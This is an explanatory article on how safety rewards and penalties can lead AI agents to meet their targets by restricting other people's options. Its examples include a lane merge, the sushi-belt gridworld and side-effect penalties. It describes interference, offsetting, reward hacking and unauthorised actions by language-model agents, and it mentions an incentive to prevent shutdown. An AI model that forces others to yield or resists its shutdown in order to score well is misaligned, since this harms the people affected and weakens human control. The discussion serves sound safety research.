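# Safety objectives that are satisfied by restricting what other agents can do

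## Two ways to meet a safety target

A safety objective is a reward, penalty or limit meant to make an accident, loss or other harm less likely. Designers build such objectives into automated cars, trading software, content filters and other AI systems that act among people and other machines. A system can meet its safety objective by behaving more carefully or by restricting what the people and machines around it can do. For example, a car that has no room to move is unlikely to hit anything. Many common objectives give both methods the same score, and restricting others can be easier for the system.

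A lane merge shows how this happens, using illustrative numbers. Car A has to move into car B's lane, and A's software is still learning to merge well. B could safely hold any of five speeds. If A doesn't adjust, the chance of a crash is 10%. If A brakes and falls in behind B, the chance drops to 2% and A loses 3 seconds. A can also speed up and close the gap in front of B, so that B must brake. This also lowers the chance of a crash to 2%, but B loses the 3 seconds instead of A, and only one of B's five speeds is still safe.

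Suppose A's designers assign 100 penalty points to a crash and 1 to each second of A's delay. The expected penalty for an action is its crash probability times 100, plus A's delay in seconds.

| A's action | Crash risk | A's delay | B's delay | B's safe speeds | Expected cost to A | Cost if B's delay counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10% | 0 s | 0 s | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Brakes | 2% | 3 s | 0 s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
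| Forces B to brake | 2% | 0 s | 3 s | 1 | 2 | 5 |

So A forces B to brake. The arithmetic is right, given that the designers put only crashes and A's own time into it.

The obvious fix is to count B's time as well. If a second of B's delay counts as much as a second of A's, braking and forcing both come to 5, and the objective doesn't favor either car yielding. If B's delay counts for less, A still forces B to yield, and if it counts for more, A brakes. Neither total includes the four speeds that B can no longer choose, because B's delay measures only the time it lost on this occasion. If a lorry were close behind B, the one speed left might be a bad one.

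### The merge as a learning problem

In machine learning, car A is called an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The reward is the number the agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding, largely through trial and error, a policy that collects the most reward over time. A tries both braking and pushing in, usually in simulation, and comes to favour whichever brought more reward, without being told which to do.

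Designers commonly add safety to this as either a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts points when something bad happens, as the 100 points for a crash do here. A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect, however much reward it could gain by exceeding it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain how the two connect in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. In the standard formulation, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some cost, such as the cost of entering an unsafe state, at or below a threshold. Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty and training the agent on r − λc, where r is the ordinary reward, c is the cost and λ is the weight on that cost. The algorithm raises λ while the agent is over the threshold and lowers it when the agent is below.

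In the merge, r is the negative of A's delay, and c is 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise. If crash risk is limited to 5%, doing nothing exceeds the limit. Braking and forcing both stay within it, but forcing has the higher r because it does not delay A.

A heavier crash penalty doesn't help either, because it multiplies only the crash risk, which is the same for braking and forcing. With a penalty of λ, braking scores −3 − 0.02λ on average and forcing scores −0.02λ, so forcing scores 3 points higher at every value of λ. If the penalty is 1,000 points instead of 100, the expected losses are 23 points for braking and 20 for forcing.

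The assumption that both options are equally risky matters a good deal, and it is the most doubtful one in the example. Forcing depends on B reacting in time, so it may well be riskier than braking in real merges. If forcing carried a 3% risk, braking would score better once the crash penalty exceeded 300 points. A large enough crash penalty can therefore favour careful driving, but only when restricting others is the riskier option.

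Stricter limits have the same problem. Kushwaha and colleagues give collision avoidance as an example of a constraint that must hold at every moment, not just on average: the distance to other vehicles must never fall below a safety margin. A can maintain that distance by dropping back or by making B drop back, and the measured distance is the same either way. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem for a shared constraint, a single safety limit that several agents must satisfy together. In its example, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, and the constraint rules out a collision but does not specify which robot waits.

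### Who bears the cost

Economists have long called effects like B's 3-second loss externalities. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes an externality as an indirect effect of one party's decision on the consumption and production opportunities of others that isn't reflected in the product's price. A polluting factory pays its own production costs but not its neighbours' medical bills, so its private cost is lower than the cost to society and it produces too much. Similarly, when A forces B to brake, A loses only 2 of the 5 seconds that the two cars lose together.

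The classic remedy is to tax the harm, as Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 for polluters. A designer can similarly subtract the harm a learning agent does to others from its reward. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) reports an experiment in which some human drivers switch to automated cars that learn which routes to take. When the automated cars learned selfishly, the remaining human drivers' journeys got longer. Penalizing each automated car for the delay its route caused other road users reduced that increase, and the automated cars' own journeys also got shorter on average. The result supports the idea that learning agents respond to such a penalty, but because the objective was travel time, not safety, it is no evidence on how often a safety objective produces the harm.

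A charge equal to the harm only brings A to the tie at 5. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) explains why such ties arise. It argues against asking only how to restrain whoever causes the damage, because the problem is reciprocal: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." With the two cars, sparing B the 3 seconds means imposing them on A, so someone has to decide which car should bear them.

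Coase thought the parties could often settle the matter by bargaining. According to Helbling, this requires well-defined property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or gap in what each side knows about the transaction. Two cars with a second or two to spare meet hardly any of these conditions, so road law settles in advance who yields. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, for instance, requires drivers who change lanes to give way to drivers in the lane they are entering. Under that rule, A brakes whether or not there is a tie.

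The legal meaning of giving way depends on what other drivers have to do. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a driver who must give way may not proceed if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. Under the stricter test in the road code of NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, the other person should not have to do anything to avoid you. On either definition, B's forced braking counts against A, although no crash occurs.

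### Suppression and own-conduct safety

**Own-conduct safety** means meeting a safety objective by changing what the agent itself does and accepting the burden itself. A does this when it brakes and loses 3 seconds. **Suppression** means meeting a safety objective by reducing other agents' options, as A does when it closes the gap. An option is an action another agent could take, or an outcome it could bring about, without disaster. B's five speeds are options, but a speed that would end in a collision is not. Losing four of the five would remove 80% of B's options. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) defines a metric, feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), that measures this kind of proportion.

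Read loosely, the definition of suppression would take in two kinds of conduct that it should leave out.

One way to meet a safety target is to withdraw one's own service. A taxi firm that keeps its cars in the depot during a snowstorm has fewer accidents, but it loses fares and its customers have to find another way home. The customers lose only what the firm was supplying, and every other driver can do what they could do before. But if a car withdraws by stopping in a live lane, it blocks road that other people were using, and they lose options that never depended on the firm.

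The other is enforcing a rule that binds everyone. A red light or a police officer's raised arm leaves a driver with only one lawful action. But the light applies equally to A and B, and both know beforehand what it requires. A's manoeuvre in the merge has neither feature, because A chose it on the spot to save time and accepted no matching limit on itself. If B were changing lanes and A were already in the lane, A would have priority and could hold a steady course while B waited. B would lose time then too, but the rule would not have entitled B to go first.

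Much of the mutual adjustment in ordinary traffic should not be called suppression. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft included a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, and two months earlier the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) had proposed revised guidance on it. Under the revision, an automated car may join from an on-ramp, slow for a traffic light or wait at an unprotected turn, even though other road users then have to adapt their speed. A would therefore be allowed to merge if B had to ease off slightly. Leaving B with one safe speed out of five probably would not be allowed, but the guidance sets no numerical limit.

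### Restriction without intent

A does not need to be hostile to B in the merge, or even to represent B as having plans of its own. An investigator who searched A's software for a scheme to hinder other drivers would find only estimates of crash risk and delay.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a plainer case. In a simulated workshop, agents share axes and hammers from a common toolshed. One agent keeps a tool for the rest of its shift after finishing with it, because walking back to the shed takes effort and it gets no reward for returning tools. Agents who need the tool cannot finish their work until the shift ends. The objective here is building things, not safety, but as in the merge, the reward omits harm to others and the agent ignores that harm. The paper quotes an earlier observation by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective about one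 aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a related effect, also without a safety objective, in which an assistant reduces a bystander's influence as a by-product of serving its user.

An agent can cause the tool to go missing through indifference alone. A safety objective can also give it an interference incentive, which is a reason to stop things that would have happened without the agent, even if no designer intended one. Other people's freedom of movement is often a source of the risk the agent must reduce, and when it is, limiting their options improves the agent's score.

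### Why an accident count cannot tell them apart

Braking every time and forcing every time both lead to about 20 crashes over a thousand merges. Either way, someone loses 3,000 seconds, and the crash total does not show who.

British road statistics provide a large real-world example that doesn't involve AI. The Policy Studies Institute's *Children's independent mobility* recalls a 1990 report by Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg, which found that between 1971 and 1990 traffic in Britain nearly doubled while the number of children killed on the roads nearly halved. Over the same period, the share of English seven- and eight-year-olds surveyed who were free to go to school without an adult fell from 80% to 9%. Parents, afraid of the traffic, had taken their children off the streets or put them in cars, and the extra car journeys increased the danger to children who still walked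 alone. Hillman and Adams, in *Children's Freedom and Safety*, concluded that accident statistics are a misleading measure of children's safety.

In both cases, a casualty count can fall while the people it is supposed to protect lose most of their freedom to move. The parallel is not exact, because parents imposed these restrictions on their own children, and no driver or machine was using them to meet a safety target.

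People who assess automated vehicles have reached a similar view of crash totals for their own reasons. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written with Britain's planned regulator in mind, advises against relying on a single measure based on traffic safety statistics. It recommends combining lagging indicators, which count harm after the fact, with leading indicators, which detect problems before a crash. Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation gives similar weight to pre-crash measures. In *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Blumenthal uses "roadmanship" to mean driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to those that arise. A measure of roadmanship could include B's sudden braking, if someone records what happens to B as well as to A.

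## Why a penalty on change can make an agent interfere

The crash penalty in the merge covers a harm that A's designers thought of in advance, but nobody can list every possible accident beforehand. A robot carrying a box across a room might knock over a vase, short out a socket or dent a wall. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) therefore considered penalising change itself. A side-effect penalty reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much its surroundings change, whatever the change is. The penalty is itself a safety objective, so experiments on it are direct evidence about safety objectives, although most of them use tiny simulated worlds.

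The simplest penalty on change measures the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes it had not caused, whether from natural processes or other agents' actions. The distance grows in the same way whatever causes the change, so an agent can keep it small either by disturbing less itself or by stopping other people from changing things. Car A had the same two options in the merge.

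### The sushi belt

The 2016 warning was based on argument alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), using a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats the sushi when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can go round the dish or push it off the belt by stepping into its square, and both routes take the same number of steps. The designers want the agent to leave the dish alone.

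At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the current state of the world and s′ is a comparison state, or baseline. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between the two, and β is the weight on the penalty.

The paper's main deviation measure, relative reachability, tracks what the agent has lost the ability to bring about. It builds on a simpler quantity. The reachability R(x; y) is near 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y quickly, and 0 if it can never get there. Formally, it is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the whole set S of possible states:

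d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Because of the "max", states that have become harder to reach add to the agent's penalty, but states that have become easier to reach do not reduce it.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state and there are 50 possible arrangements of agent and dish, 40 of them with the dish still uneaten. Suppose also that γ is 1, so speed doesn't matter. At the start the agent can reach all 50 arrangements. If it walks round the dish, the person eats it, and the agent can never reach those 40 again. Relative reachability is then 40/50, or 0.8, and the agent loses 0.8β points on every remaining step. With β at 10 and two steps to go, it loses 16 points and finishes with 34. If it pushes the dish off the belt instead, and could still push it back, it finishes with the full 50 points. The two routes are equally long, so pushing the dish off scores higher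 for any β above zero.

Krakovna and colleagues scored their agents on a scale where 0 means taking the dish and 1 means the desired behaviour. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. An agent penalised using relative reachability from the starting state scored 0, even with the best of the eight values of β the researchers tried, so the person was less likely to get the meal than with no penalty.

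A cruder measure, unreachability, did not cause interference. Its penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. In the sushi world the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and gives the agent no reason to prefer either route. But a constant penalty can't prevent damage either. In another gridworld the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it in any direction rules out a return to the starting state, so the penalty is again 1, and the agent takes the shorter route, which wedges the box in a corner.

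### Choosing the baseline

Using the inaction baseline instead removes the agent's reason to take the dish. This baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would eat the dish in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. Every deviation measure with this baseline scored close to 1 on the sushi belt.

The inaction baseline creates its own problem, which researchers call offsetting. In a third gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline and is penalized on each remaining step of the 20-step episode. The agent can avoid that penalty by collecting the 50 points, putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Agents with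 discounted relative reachability did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The problem disappeared when γ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses of reachability, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and therefore not penalized.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so breaking it would bring a new penalty.

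The table gives results from the 2018 gridworlds. "Good" stands where the paper reports good performance without a figure.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, starting state | no interference | good | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | good | near 1 |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | near 1 | good | near 1 |

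Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a step later. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step, so the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such harm, the methods in the 2018 and 2019 papers simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, once from the current state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

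### Attainable utility preservation

The method that Turner and colleagues built on this baseline, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals the agent could achieve instead of states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The penalty for an action is

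Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. The training reward is the task reward minus this sum, after scaling and multiplication by a weight λ.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Gains are included because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

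In one of the paper's five tests, which resembles the sushi belt, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. An agent with no penalty let the pallet through, and so did the full method, which used a stepwise baseline and 30 random reward functions. When the researchers replaced that baseline with the starting state and kept the rest of the penalty, the agent acted to stop the pallet. With the inaction baseline, the agent let the pallet through but put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. Only the full method passed all five tests. Since these versions differed only in their baselines, the comparison is good evidence that the baseline caused the interference.

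In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) point out that all these measures track what the agent itself can reach or achieve, and contrast them with measures of human capability. The formula has no term for the person at the end of the belt. In the 50-arrangement illustration, an agent that takes the dish can reach all 50 arrangements, compared with only 10 under the inaction baseline. Relative reachability therefore registers no loss and does not penalize the missed meal. Attainable utility preservation could penalize it, but only because the agent has gained abilities, not because the person has lost something. A better baseline therefore removes a reason for suppression but does not penalize suppression itself.

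### The future-tasks method

The 2018 and 2019 papers described interference through examples. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave it a formal definition. They start from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase rules out every later task that needs a vase. Their method pays the agent an extra reward for keeping such tasks possible:

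r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is now the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task i from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, and β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

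In the sushi belt example, this reward has the same fault as relative reachability measured from the starting state. Once the person has eaten the dish, every future task that requires it is impossible, so the agent gains by stopping the person from eating it.

To define the fault exactly, the paper removes the current task's reward and leaves only r_aux. Let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total of r_aux that a policy π can expect to collect from the initial state s₀, and let π′ be the reference behaviour, which the paper calls the baseline policy. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy π_int for which

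W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

Under this definition, an agent has an interference incentive if it could gain by departing from the reference behaviour even with no task to do. The definition doesn't mention harm or other people. If the reference behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that gains by putting out a fire has an interference incentive, just like one that gains by taking a meal. Whether an agent has this incentive therefore depends on the choice of π′, which the paper assumes the designer has already made.

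#### Filtering out tasks

The remedy adds an imaginary second agent. This reference agent starts each future task from s′, the state the world would be in if the first agent had followed π′ from the beginning. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so the slower of the two sets the value:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is 0. On the sushi belt, the reference agent arrives after the meal and can't complete any task that needs the dish. The real agent therefore earns nothing for those tasks even if it has saved the dish.

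The proof that this works is short when the environment is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. The formula then reduces to the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), so the agent cannot receive more than Vᵢ(s′). If it follows the reference behaviour, s and s′ are the same state and it receives exactly Vᵢ(s′). No other policy can do better, so there is no interference incentive.

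The argument fails when outcomes are random, because the real and imagined worlds can turn out differently. Suppose the person eats the dish only half the time, and ignore delays. If the agent leaves the dish alone, it gets reward from a task that needs the dish only when the dish survives in both worlds, which happens with probability 1/4. If the agent takes the dish first, the dish has to survive only in the reference agent's world, which happens with probability 1/2. Interfering therefore doubles the agent's expected reward from those tasks. Krakovna and colleagues proved their result for the deterministic case and left random environments to later work. People are rarely predictable enough for the guarantee to apply outside a simulation.

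#### The experiments

The 2020 paper compared four kinds of agent: one with no extra reward, one with a reward for being able to return to the starting state, one with the future-tasks reward but no reference agent, and one with both. It tested them on the sushi belt and in worlds where the agent could collide with a vase, wedge a box in a corner or trap boxes while collecting coins. It also tested an approximate version in which a neural network estimates the values of future tasks. The figures are average interferences per episode for the sushi belt and average side effects per episode for the other worlds.

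| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Approximate, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

In its exact form, the future-tasks reward prevented every side effect, but without the reference agent it also made the agent take the dish in every episode. In this version of the sushi world, the route that interferes is longer, so an agent with no extra reward never took it, while the penalised agent made the detour to reach the dish. Adding the reference agent changed only the sushi column, so it removed the interference without reducing protection against side effects.

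The approximate version matters more for practical use because the exact version ran out of memory in a world with three boxes. Even with the reference agent in place, the approximate version still interfered about once in 20 episodes.

### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

The future-tasks method compares the agent's behavior with inaction since the start of the episode, the baseline that had led to offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues defended this choice with an example in which an agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. A comparison with inaction since the start of the episode does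 give the agent a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explained how it differs from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The agent opens the door only as a means to its task, but keeping the vase intact is the purpose of the task. The available baselines either permitted both kinds of offsetting or gave the agent no incentive for either, and Lindner and colleagues called the problem unsolved. One proposal was to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. They objected that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

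Inaction can also be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues observed that a robot that suddenly stops acting while it holds a heavy box may drop it, and a driving system that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. If an agent's reference behaviour ends in disaster, the agent can do a lot of damage and still be no worse than the reference. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road where doing nothing leads to a crash at any point, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if A would hit B by doing nothing, then forcing B to brake hard looks like an improvement on the baseline, even though A could have braked instead. The 2018 paper suggested following the road as a better reference for a car, but noted that such a reference is hard to define without tying it to one task.

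A penalty on change can also make an agent too passive. In a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost any action will lead to a very different outcome from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues argued that a strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one would allow real damage.

### Tests with language-model agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues had given: it penalises an action only once and does not penalise doing nothing. By then, much of the practical concern about side effects had moved to language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made an unauthorised change,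 such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

Penalties reduce this kind of damage. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty during training cut harmful actions about sixfold on a benchmark of real shell commands. Task success showed no statistically significant change, although the small models tested rarely succeeded at all. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), a penalty cut the share of harmful favours between agents from 43.9% to 24.1%, while favours overall fell from 77.5% to 70.5% of tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by penalising actions that several overseers score differently from a cautious default.

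Unlike the starting-state penalty, these penalties apply only to what the agent itself does, such as deleting files or breaking another team's software. An agent can't reduce them by stopping someone else from changing something, so the incentive found on the sushi belt should not arise in the same form. The results show that a penalty can reduce the damage an agent does itself, but they don't test whether a penalty on change in general would lead a language-model agent to obstruct other people.

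Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the older experiments by giving language models text versions of nine gridworlds from 2017. The text described the grid and the available moves but did not mention side effects. In the box world, where the maximum score was about 45, all four models scored between 6 and 10 points lower on a hidden safety measure than on the reward they could observe. However, the models had no side-effect penalty, and none of the nine worlds was equivalent to the sushi belt, so the direct evidence that such a penalty produces interference still comes from the small gridworlds of 2018 to 2020.

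Applying those penalties to language-model agents would also require a world model to predict what would have happened without the agent. Gridworld researchers could use a perfect simulator. Djaffal and colleagues asked five language models to write such world models for simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 of those matched the reference model exactly. If a world model leaves out the person at the end of the belt, the agent can take the dish without predicting that anyone will go hungry.

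## Simulated merging: when a collision penalty is met by making others brake

Collision penalties are more familiar than penalties on change, and many researchers study them in simulated highway merging, where learning cars drive among simulated humans who follow fixed rules. Most of the rewards in these studies include a safety objective, but few of the studies set out to test whether that objective leads to suppression. The researchers do publish their reward formulas, which show which effects on other drivers change the reward. Much of the evidence therefore comes from reading each formula alongside its results.

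### What a merging reward counts

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, trained automated cars to merge among human-driven ones, using a reward with four terms:

r = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ

Here k stands for each of the four terms, and each w is the weight on one of them. The researchers made the collision weight much larger than the others. The table shows how the score of a merging car, A, changes when it cuts in and the driver behind, B, has to brake.

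| Term | What it scores | Effect on A's score when B brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, r_c | −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | None, if B brakes in time |
| Speed, r_s | A's own speed, from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s | None, and A avoids slowing down |
| Headway, r_h | log(distance ahead ÷ distance A covers in 1.2 s) | None, because it covers only the road in front of A |
| Waiting, r_m | A penalty that grows towards the end of the ramp | The penalty ends sooner |

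None of the four terms gets worse for A when B brakes, and the waiting term gives A more reason to merge as it nears the end of the ramp. The waiting term equals −exp(−(x − L)²/10L), where x is the distance A has travelled along the ramp and L is the ramp's length. On a 100-metre ramp, it is about −0.08 at the halfway point, −0.67 at 80 metres and −1 at the end.

The headway term can even reward A for crowding B. Suppose traffic is moving at 20 m/s, there are 40 metres between B and the car ahead, and A is 5 metres long. If A settles in the middle of the gap, it has 17.5 metres in front of it and scores log(17.5/24), or −0.32. If it sits 5 metres in front of B, it has 30 metres in front of it and scores log(30/24), or 0.22.

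A's reward reflects B's loss only if B is also automated. During training, each automated car receives the average of its own reward and the rewards of neighbouring automated cars. If B is automated and slows from 25 to 15 m/s, the speed term in its reward falls by 0.5, and if A and B are the only cars in the group, A's reward falls by half that amount. A human driver has no reward to include in the average, so if B is human, B's slowing does not lower A's reward.

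### Penalties that depend on priority

*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) makes the collision penalty depend on who has priority. If a merging car and a car on the main road collide, both lose points, but the merging car loses more. The penalty applies only after a crash, so the merging car avoids it if the driver on the main road brakes in time.

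A designer could cover those cases by penalizing A for forcing other drivers to brake. With the illustrative numbers of the two-car merge, A loses 2 points if it forces B to brake and 5 if it brakes itself, so any added penalty above 3 points would lead A to brake. If the penalty applied only to hard braking, A could still merge in a way that makes B ease off, and several drivers could each lose a little time without any penalty to A.

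Hu and colleagues argued that a car that always yields to traffic with priority might never get onto a busy road, and they wanted theirs to make use of other drivers' willingness to cooperate. In the first stage of training, the learning car met robot cars that never yielded to a merging car, so it learned to obey the right of way and could not learn to rely on their braking. In the second, it learned to negotiate by driving in a group of eight learning cars with different levels of cooperativeness, and the training objective gave 30% of its weight to their joint reward. A delay to any of the eight cars also lowers the joint reward, because the reward for getting through the merge shrinks the later it comes.

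### What a heavy collision penalty leaves open

Chen and colleagues put safety first by giving collisions a large weight, but that weight does not determine which cars should slow down. Their automated cars were on both the ramp and the highway, and at least three kinds of behaviour could keep collisions rare.

Merging cars could avoid collisions through their own conduct by waiting for larger gaps. Automated cars on the highway could drop back to make room. Merging cars could also cut in and rely on the drivers behind them to brake. Measuring speed separately on each road and counting hard braking behind each merge would help distinguish these behaviors.

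As the two-car merge showed, a heavier penalty favours careful driving only where forcing the merge is the riskier choice. In a simulator, that depends on how the other drivers react. If they reliably brake whenever a car appears in front of them, cutting in is safer than it would be on a real road, and the collision penalty does little to discourage it.

### Opening a gap in dense traffic

A car can merge by waiting for a gap only if one eventually appears. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated a ramp joining a lane of cars that moved at about 5 m/s, some less than 2 metres apart. The cars in the lane had priority, so where the gaps were too small, the merging car could get in only if one of them yielded.

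The learning car received a reward of −1 for a collision and +1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge. Future rewards lost 5% of their value with each half-second step, which penalized the car's own delay but not any delay it caused other cars. At 5 m/s, the last 50 metres take 10 seconds, so the +1 is worth 0.36 to a car that merges now. If merging now carries a 10% risk of collision, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.36 − 0.1, or about 0.22. Waiting 10 seconds and then merging with no risk gives an expected reward of only 0.13.

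Each simulated driver in the lane had a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The driver yielded if the merging car's time to reach the merge point was less than c times their own. With c at 1, the driver yielded to any car that would get there first. With c at 0.5, the merging car had to get there in less than half the driver's time, and with c at 0, the driver ignored it until it had crossed the merge point.

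The learning car could not observe c directly, so one version estimated it with Bayes' rule. It predicted how the driver would move if cooperative and if uncooperative, then shifted its belief towards whichever prediction better matched what the driver did. In an example run, the car slowed as it approached the traffic, detected a cooperative driver after 13 seconds and had merged by 18 seconds.

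Across 1,000 simulated merges, a learning car with no information about how cooperative other drivers were collided in 2% of cases. When it had their true cooperation levels or its own estimates of them, it collided in about 0.6%. This information made the car safer without making it wait for an empty stretch of road. Bouton and colleagues measured collisions, crossing time and failures to merge, but not the delay or braking of the drivers who let the car in.

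In the study, cars trained in dense traffic from the start learned to stay on the ramp, so they avoided collisions but never merged. Cars learned to merge only when training began with lighter traffic. A collision penalty can therefore produce extreme caution as well as assertiveness, depending on what the car experiences during training.

#### Probing for a driver who yields

In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) trained a car to change lanes before it ran out of road. The surrounding cars were 4 metres long and had only 0.5 to 3 metres between them. The car learned to edge repeatedly into the target lane until it found a place to move in.

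The driver model helps to explain why this worked. When another car came into view at the edge of the lane, the driver had a fixed probability of slowing down every 0.2 seconds. If that probability was 0.3, the chance of the driver slowing at least once within a second was 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so a merging car that persisted could usually get even a fairly uncooperative driver to slow down. Once the car was directly in front, the driver always slowed.

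The car succeeded in 80% to 90.5% of attempts, depending on how the other drivers behaved. Planners that predicted the other cars would stay at a constant speed succeeded in 18% to 36%. The published reward covers the learning car's speed, position, comfort and progress towards the lane change, but has no collision term, so these results are evidence about how gap-opening develops, not about a safety objective. The two other performance measures, time to merge and minimum distance to other vehicles, also describe only the learning car.

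#### Why this can be ordinary negotiation

Human drivers open gaps in the same way. A driver edges towards the next lane, and someone behind either leaves room or closes up. If they leave room, the first driver merges; if not, the first driver tries again further on. Without this, traffic from a busy ramp might never get in. The driver who leaves room accepts a small delay that they could have refused.

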